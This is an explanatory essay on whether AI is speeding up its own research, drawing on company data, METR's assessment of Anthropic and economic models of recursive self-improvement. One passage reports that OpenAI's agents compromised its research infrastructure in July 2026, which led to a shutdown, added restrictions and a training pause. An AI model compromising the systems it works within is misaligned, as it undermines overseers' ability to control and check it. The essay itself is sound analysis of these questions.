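The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is evidence that people now hand over whole tasks where they used to hand over steps. OpenAI says it reached a similar goal in September: an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

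### More copies at work

Once a model can do a task alone for hours, one person can run several copies of it. Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer hours in total than its people. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. Mint reported that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. That number can't be compared with OpenAI's without a matching figure for human hours.

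If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, 3.1 extra workdays for each human workday would raise research effort 4.1-fold. With a duplication exponent of one-half, progress would then double. The true gain is smaller, because people had to step in during over half of the successful longer tasks. Agents also do a different mix of work from people. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by research activity and found growth in every category from January to August, especially in technical help and monitoring experiments, but high-level planning remained a tiny share. Researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although they had many more chips.

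Anthropic reports an experiment in which a team of AI agents outperformed two people on a research problem with a clear measure of success. The problem was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored results on a scale where 0% is what the weak supervisor achieves alone and 100% is what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. The two people reached about 23% in roughly a week. The team of Claude agents, which proposed and tested their own hypotheses and shared their findings, reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 in computing costs.

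If the two people worked full-time, they spent about 80 hours in total, a tenth of the agents' 800. The difference in results may be due partly to better ideas and partly to more attempts, but nobody tested what people would have achieved in 800 hours. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which let the agents recognise their best attempt immediately.

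### Research judgement

Anthropic tested Claude's judgement using past sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Various Claude models were given only the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also given the rest of the session, judged whether the researcher's or the model's idea was better. It preferred the model's idea 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

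These were moments when the person had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the person's choice had been strong, the models' ideas were better only about 20% of the time. If both rates apply to Mythos Preview, it would make the better choice overall only if people went wrong in more than about two-thirds of cases:

0.64p + 0.20(1 − p) > 0.5, so p > 0.68

where *p* is the share of moments at which the person chose badly. Claude does not have to be the better judge to be useful, however. A researcher who can recognise the better of two suggestions gains from a colleague who is right one time in five when the researcher's own choice was already strong.

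In a harder test, researchers would give agents the question behind an unpublished paper and ask the people who wrote it to judge the result. They may not be neutral about another paper on the same question, but they are best able to notice a weak argument behind working code.

Other evidence on judgement is mixed. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that generated its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop at a leading conference. They also report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fails to solve some research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

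Anthropic argues that AI's weak judgement may matter less than it seems. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Between them, progress mostly comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. But Anthropic also reports that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue, and that human review of code has become a bottleneck. When trying things takes little effort, choosing among them becomes a larger share of the remaining work. Anthropic's argument therefore supports a large speed-up from execution alone, but not an unlimited one.

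### Whether the models improve faster

A company could use its models heavily and still progress no faster, so a measure of how quickly the models improve is better evidence than counts of code or agents. Until late 2026 the evidence for a large speed-up was weak. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on risks from its models and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's objections included the small sample and coarse questions of a staff survey. A trial METR ran in 2025 showed how misleading self-reports can be. Experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

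It is also unclear how much faster progress would become if staff really were several times more productive. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, not forty. If that is right, a real fourfold gain would already have had a dramatic effect, which is a reason to doubt the poll.

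In September 2026 Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document that accompanies the model's release, that it had found no sustained twofold speed-up caused by AI. The newsletter article *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the card's estimate as at least 1.5 times, and notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

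On 5 November METR published an assessment that Globaia lists as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to unreleased models' results, data on training and interviews with staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

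The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A slightly earlier Anthropic system card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of 1.7, mainly because it left out the newest unreleased models. METR was confident that the change was not caused by faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to build a model. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that roughly 80% of the acceleration was due to AI.

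These figures conflict less with the September system card than they seem to. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7, which is less than a doubling. METR's range does include a doubling caused by AI, and opinions differ on what that implies. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

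METR's estimate relies on an index of tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement in general ability. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make progress measured against it look faster. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and, according to Infobae, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the details would help others go faster.

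METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its work, although KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that AI companies give it access to their models. METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with the company's private data and said that the report understated the acceleration. METR's assessment is the best evidence available on the question, but it concerns one company, and readers have to trust METR's judgement about data they cannot see.

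METR also polled staff informally, and those with access to the best internal model said that they were on average about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI, around double what they had said of Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. They can be compatible with a company that moves only about twice as fast, because if AI speeds up half of the work twelvefold and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole runs about 1.8 times as fast. The unchanged half may include the most important contributions to training, which AI cannot yet make on its own, according to McCandlish's summary of the report.

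### Copying a trained skill

A human researcher who masters a method has to teach it to each colleague separately. A company trains a model once, and every copy has the same skill from the start. Copying therefore avoids the repeated teaching that Romer saw as necessary for passing on human ability. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's, the chips of one such company could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

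Each copy still needs chips, and so do training and experiments. OpenAI's staff had other uses for chips when the company restricted work on Astra, its newest model, on 7 August 2026 because of security concerns. The number of chips used for Astra-class training experiments fell by 59% over the following week, but staff assigned more chips to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Copying therefore removes the limit on how many minds can share a skill, but processing power becomes the new limit.

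When one copy of a model learns something during a task, the other copies do not automatically learn it. It can leave notes or code for them, much as the agents in Anthropic's supervision experiment shared findings, but the lesson enters the model's weights only when the company retrains it. Copies of one model may also lack the variety that Hall valued in the scientific community.

The other difference is that a round of AI development is much shorter than a round of schooling. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR lists under the code names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training in July, August to September and September to October 2026. Large training runs can take three months or more, so companies evidently overlap their projects, and they can also improve an existing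 model with further training instead of starting again. Staff can use a finished model to help develop the next one almost immediately. A round of schooling takes roughly a generation, or 25 years, which would be long enough for a hundred three-month rounds of AI development.

People still set part of that pace. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with more restrictions. For two weeks it also paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its safeguards. A model that could do research without supervision would not have shortened the pause, which was meant to check what models were doing.

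### Short rounds that still need people

In 2025 and 2026, research tools improved, the number of researchers at work rose, and some of the new workers were AI systems that became more skilled with each version. These systems are both tool and worker, unlike a printing press or a chip-design program. Human brains did not change, and the evidence of better machine judgement is weaker than the evidence of faster execution.

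Company staff and their models made the improvements together to build better models. Engelbart's group had the same aim, but AI companies do much more of the relevant work themselves.

They could repeat the step, and Anthropic did so several times within 2026. METR saw no strong evidence of obstacles that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this view and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. Whether the loop can keep accelerating depends on how strong its feedback is and how hard new ideas are to find.

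The speed-up has so far appeared in benchmark scores, over about a year. World output still grows by a few per cent a year. Even if the pace of AI research really doubled, output growth would take time to rise, because businesses have to change how they work before better models raise their output.

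## Whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration

A doubling in the pace of AI research could be a one-time gain that later fades, or the start of a process that keeps speeding up. To tell these apart, economists ask what would happen if a company stopped buying chips and hiring people. If its progress kept accelerating through better algorithms, data and code alone, that would be a software-driven intelligence explosion.

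Software is the natural place to look for self-sustaining acceleration because a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips depend on factories and data centres that take years to build.

### When AI does all the research

Chan and colleagues start from a company that has automated all its research. They write *A* for the quality of its software and *E* for the research effort its AI systems supply, and they use the idea production function:

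dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

*E* depends on *A*. If new software halves the computing needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many, so E = kA, where *k* is a constant. Substituting this and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate

g = cA^(λ−β)

where c = k^λ. When λ is greater than β, every improvement in software raises the growth rate, because the extra researchers more than make up for the greater difficulty of the next idea. When λ is smaller, growth slows down. This is the earlier condition that λθ must exceed β, with a feedback strength θ of exactly 1.

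For their example, Chan and colleagues average estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three areas of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. For growth to become ten times faster, software quality has to double log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, times. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, this takes about 17 months. A year's progress at the original pace would then take about five weeks.

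A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. Doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by 2.6, whereas progress would less than double if researchers duplicated one another's work. The ratio of λ to β alone determines whether growth accelerates, but the gap between them determines how quickly. If λ were 0.5 and the ratio stayed the same, β would be 0.36, the gap would be 0.14, and growth would take nearly four years to become ten times faster.

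The ratio is uncertain too. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but only the 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. Companies were adding chips quickly in the years these estimates cover, so some of the progress attributed to software may have needed the extra chips. The Transformer, for instance, brings large gains only when training uses a lot of computing. Chan and colleagues think this makes the ratio look too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training, which makes the ratio look too low.

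### Researchers in proportion to capability

The step from better software to more research effort, E = kA, is reasonable when the software makes AI researchers cheaper to run. But software can also make them more capable, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a gain in ability is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that effective researchers rise in strict proportion to capability, and call this assumption "potentially questionable". If *E* instead rises as A^θ, their figures give these results:

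| Feedback strength θ | λθ − β | Each doubling compared with the last | Doublings until growth is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.31 | 24% longer | Never |
| 0.72 | 0 | The same | Never |
| 1 | 0.39 | 24% shorter | 8.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.09 | 53% shorter | 3.0 |

They note that θ could exceed 1 if even a huge number of mediocre researchers cannot replace one genius, because a gain in ability would then be worth more than a proportional gain in numbers. But θ could also be lower if greater general ability helps little with the remaining research.

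### Why capability and efficiency must both improve

Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, avoids the problem by splitting research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. AI progress then helps research in two ways. Greater capability increases the share of tasks AI can do, while greater efficiency provides more AI labour per chip on the tasks it can already do.

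His equation also includes a number σ between 0 and 1, which measures how far plenty of work on one task can make up for too little on another. At σ = 0 it cannot do so at all, so fast coding is worthless if nobody decides what to test. Two further quantities describe how AI progress feeds back:

- *η* is the percentage rise in AI labour per chip that follows from a 1% rise in technology.
- *μ* is the percentage fall in the share of tasks that only people can do, again for a 1% rise in technology.

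With chips and human researchers fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these conditions hold:

Efficiency: λη > β

Capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β

If only efficiency improves fast enough, people become the bottleneck. Suppose AI can do a share *α* of the tasks and its labour on them is unlimited. All the human researchers can then concentrate on the remaining tasks, and the most research the company can do, as a multiple of what its people could do alone, is

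1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

| Share of tasks AI can do | Most research possible when σ = 0 | When σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | About 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | About 130,000 times |

Tadepalli prefers the second value of σ. At either value, each row has a ceiling that faster or cheaper AI cannot raise.

If capability improves fast enough but efficiency does not, the company runs short of AI labour. Suppose its chips supply three times as much labour as its human researchers do. Total effort then cannot exceed four times the human effort, even if AI learns to do every task, because each new ability spreads the same labour over more tasks. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so growth slows. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth in models of human research, since both supply the extra researchers needed to keep progress going.

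### Tadepalli's estimates

Each condition requires a ratio to exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading companies about 2.4-fold. These estimates give a ratio of 1.07, meaning that each doubling of research effort slightly more than doubles efficiency.

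Capability is harder to measure, because no one has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He calculates from the time people took on METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he credits 46% of this growth to software and the rest to chips. After allowing for σ and the growth of research staff, he gets a ratio of 3.45.

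He then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn at random from the range of published evidence:

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability ratio | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency ratio | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from past AI development. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, since it was the lower ratio in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all his other inputs combined.

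The ratio of 1.07 depends on how he weighs four sources. Three give yearly growth rates between 0.92 and 1.17 on a logarithmic scale. The fourth, which counts only gains that do not depend on model size, gives 0.09. Dropping the fourth and splitting its weight between the other two sources on model training would raise the ratio to about 1.24, while using only the fourth would lower it to 0.1.

The capability ratio has a different weakness. Tadepalli uses only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours to estimate how much work lies in long tasks, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Research projects can last months, so he is extrapolating far beyond his data.

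He states four limits himself:

- The model covers only the chips that run AI researchers. It leaves out those needed for experiments, which he considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.
- The data are weak and come from different periods.
- An AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task, so the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement.
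- Some tasks always remain for people, so the model cannot describe fully automated research.

Efficiency gains mostly add AI workers, which was Hanson's route to faster growth. Yudkowsky's better minds are closer to what Tadepalli calls capability, though the match is loose because the model also counts better work on an existing task as efficiency. If the estimates are right, the doubt about the loop is whether a fixed number of chips can run enough AI workers.

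### Chips for experiments

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing, which is similar to σ and measures how far more thinking can make up for less computing. If it is above 1, an intelligence explosion is possible, provided the returns to research are high enough. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find, in which case human researchers alone could have set off an explosion.

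Whitfill and Wu studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to staff, the companies used more computing per employee, and the size of this shift implies an elasticity of substitution between computing and staff of 2.58. But models also grew, and testing an idea for a large model may take a large experiment. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw computing with the number of near-full-scale experiments a company could run, the estimate fell to −0.10. The true figure cannot be negative, and this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true figure is zero, extra AI researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

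Neither estimate is firm. Both rest on only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. They admit that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. When they calculated the price of computing differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold, although they describe their results as similar in every check.

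Small experiments may be enough to get around the shortage. If results from models a thousandth of full size carry over, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful tests. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small models. But a fixed advantage does not remove the ceiling, so AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. More efficient algorithms do not help by themselves either, because they increase what the chips can do in training and in experiments by the same factor.

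Another reply is that Whitfill and Wu treat all research labour as alike, although researchers differ in quality. A shortage of chips limits how many ideas a company can test, but not how good those ideas are. In the model where only the best idea counts, a company that can test only 100 ideas gains nothing from more researchers of the same ability, but it gains a lot if their average idea improves. A shortage of experiments would therefore hurt Hanson's route more than Yudkowsky's, provided AI systems learn to choose experiments better than people do.

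### The time between rounds

Most growth models treat improvement as continuous, but a new AI system takes time to build and test. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) defines the generation time as the time each round of the feedback loop takes. Ord proves that output can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If every round takes at least a month, at most 12 rounds fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount.

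He illustrates the exception with a model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. If the researchers are AIs running on the chips they design, each doubling of chip speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But real chip factories cannot keep shortening the time between doublings like this.

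Many processes can grow faster than exponentially without ever reaching infinity. If each round adds the square of current ability, the exponent itself grows exponentially in a model with fixed rounds, while a continuous model reaches infinity in a finite time. The equation dy/dt = y^a reaches infinity when *a* is above 1 because it assumes that each gain feeds back instantly.

A large training run can take about three months, and companies can shorten this delay but not remove it. In Chan and colleagues' example, the third doubling already takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. If the AI systems doing the research are instead replaced only once every three months, growth takes about three years to become ten times faster, rather than 17 months.

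Ord expects that in an explosion, growth would speed up while AI shortened each round of improvement, settle at a fast exponential rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off. He adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year and bring many of the same dangers.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a reproduction number like the one for an epidemic:

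R = (share of a gain that reaches the next system × its effect on research) / rate at which research gets harder

In the notation used here, *R* is λθ/β, so acceleration is again self-sustaining if and only if a ratio exceeds 1. In his basic model, adding chips or staff speeds up progress but does not change *R*. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence of a self-sustaining loop, and a loop that has just crossed the threshold may look ordinary at first.

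A delay does not change the threshold, but it limits how fast a company can pull ahead of its old path beyond that threshold. However much research the company does, a small lead can grow at a rate of at most ln(*R*) divided by the delay. With a delay of six months, the lead takes at least six months to double if *R* is 2, and at least 3.6 years if *R* is 1.1.

Burtsev also shows that several companies can cross the threshold together when none does so alone. If each of two companies has an *R* of 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from what it learns from the other, their combined *R* is 1.1. The leaks that stopped Engelbart from gaining a lasting lead could therefore strengthen the whole field's feedback.

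### Exhausted opportunities

Even a strong feedback loop stops if there are no improvements left to find. Burtsev models a research approach with a fixed limit, such as the best that one kind of AI system could do. Research gets harder without bound near the limit, so *R* eventually falls below 1. A breakthrough can raise the limit and start a new burst of progress.

His scenarios measure the time to reach two levels of ability, one he labels human-level general AI and one far beyond it:

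| Feedback | Years to the first level | Years to the second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 96 |
| Always below the threshold | 21 | 74 |
| Slightly above it for a time | 13 | 25 |
| Far above it for a time | 4.5 | 5 |

Burtsev chose the parameters to illustrate the possibilities and did not estimate them from data. In the model, even feedback that never reaches the threshold saves 22 years on the way to the second level, so an AI loop could matter a great deal without being self-sustaining.

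In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He leaves aside whether "general intelligence" is a clear idea and whether machines can match people. He challenges the assumptions about growth, largely by arguing that opportunities for improvement get used up.

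One of his objections is that the claim's defenders bear the burden of proof, because the claim requires very fast growth to continue while intelligence rises many times over, and few quantities grow that way. He cites a well-known 1960 model that extrapolated accelerating population growth and reached an infinite world population in 2026. The actual population is a little over eight billion. He concludes that people should give the claim little credence until its defenders offer strong evidence, not just a few suggestive considerations.

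This is a fair demand to make of anyone who predicts orders of magnitude. Recent models imply only that growth could become perhaps ten times faster for a while, and Chan and colleagues accept that physical limits must eventually end it. Thorstad also wrote before METR reported a speed-up at Anthropic, though one year of faster progress at one company is far from the sustained growth he asks about. His example of population growth supports both sides, because that growth accelerated for thousands of years before it slowed.

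Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. He takes the growing research effort behind progress in chips as evidence that the same will happen in AI.

The models above all include this effect as β, and the open question is whether AI researchers can improve fast enough to offset it. Chips are weak evidence for Thorstad's argument, because their β was only about 0.2. If better chips had made all chip research proportionally more productive, the feedback would have been several times stronger than needed to sustain acceleration. The falling productivity of human researchers shows how hard the ideas were to find, but not what researchers who improved with each round would have achieved.

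### Measuring the strength of the loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a series of simple models to study whether to expect AI progress to accelerate. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who wrote it with seven colleagues, explain this aim in a July note for METR (2026). According to Chan and colleagues, the paper concentrates on "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training chips. An intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense, which squeezes years of progress into months, requires acceleration that is both self-sustaining and fast.

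Like Tadepalli, Cunningham and his colleagues distinguish capability from efficiency. According to Tadepalli, they aim to measure directly how strongly each responds to the other parts of the loop. Tadepalli instead builds his ratios from a detailed model of tasks, which requires more assumptions but lets him use historical data. Drawing on Cunningham and his colleagues' paper, Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

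Better estimates would need figures that companies do not publish, such as how they divide research spending between staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Ord doubts that even good measurements could settle the matter, because whether growth becomes explosive depends on how the feedback loop behaves at every later level of ability, and a loop that is weak now can strengthen later. He would still count a ratio above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and recommends that companies report their generation times as well.

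### What the ratio means for past improvements

All these models include feedback through the quality of researchers, even the versions in which progress slows. Yudkowsky's observation that AI closes a loop is therefore not enough to set AI apart from schooling or science. Whether progress speeds up or slows depends on how strong the loop is compared with how hard the next idea is to find.

The required feedback strength, θ, differs between fields. Ho and Whitfill's averages imply that AI software needs a θ above 0.72, while the estimate for the American economy was 3. A θ of 1 would therefore be enough for AI research but far too weak for the economy. AI progress could accelerate without setting off the same process elsewhere, although cheap AI workers could still raise economic growth in the way Hanson describes.

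The chip industry shows why a strong feedback loop in one part of research may not be enough. Chip designers' productivity rose almost as fast as chip density, a feedback strength of nearly 1 in design, yet the industry needed ever more researchers. One explanation, based on Tadepalli's capability condition, is that the software sped up only some tasks, and the tasks left to people held back the rest.

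AI systems are taking over a growing share of research tasks, which no earlier tool did so quickly. If that continues, AI could be the first loop to meet the capability condition, and whether it stalled or exploded would then depend on efficiency. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 is so close to the threshold that progress would barely accelerate. Once efficiency determines the pace, each doubling of cumulative research would raise the growth rate by only about 5%, and growth would need about 47 doublings to become ten times faster. A ratio of 0.99 would look almost the same for a long time. The best current estimate therefore lies close to Yudkowsky's keyhole between stalling and exploding, though its interval is wide enough to include both.
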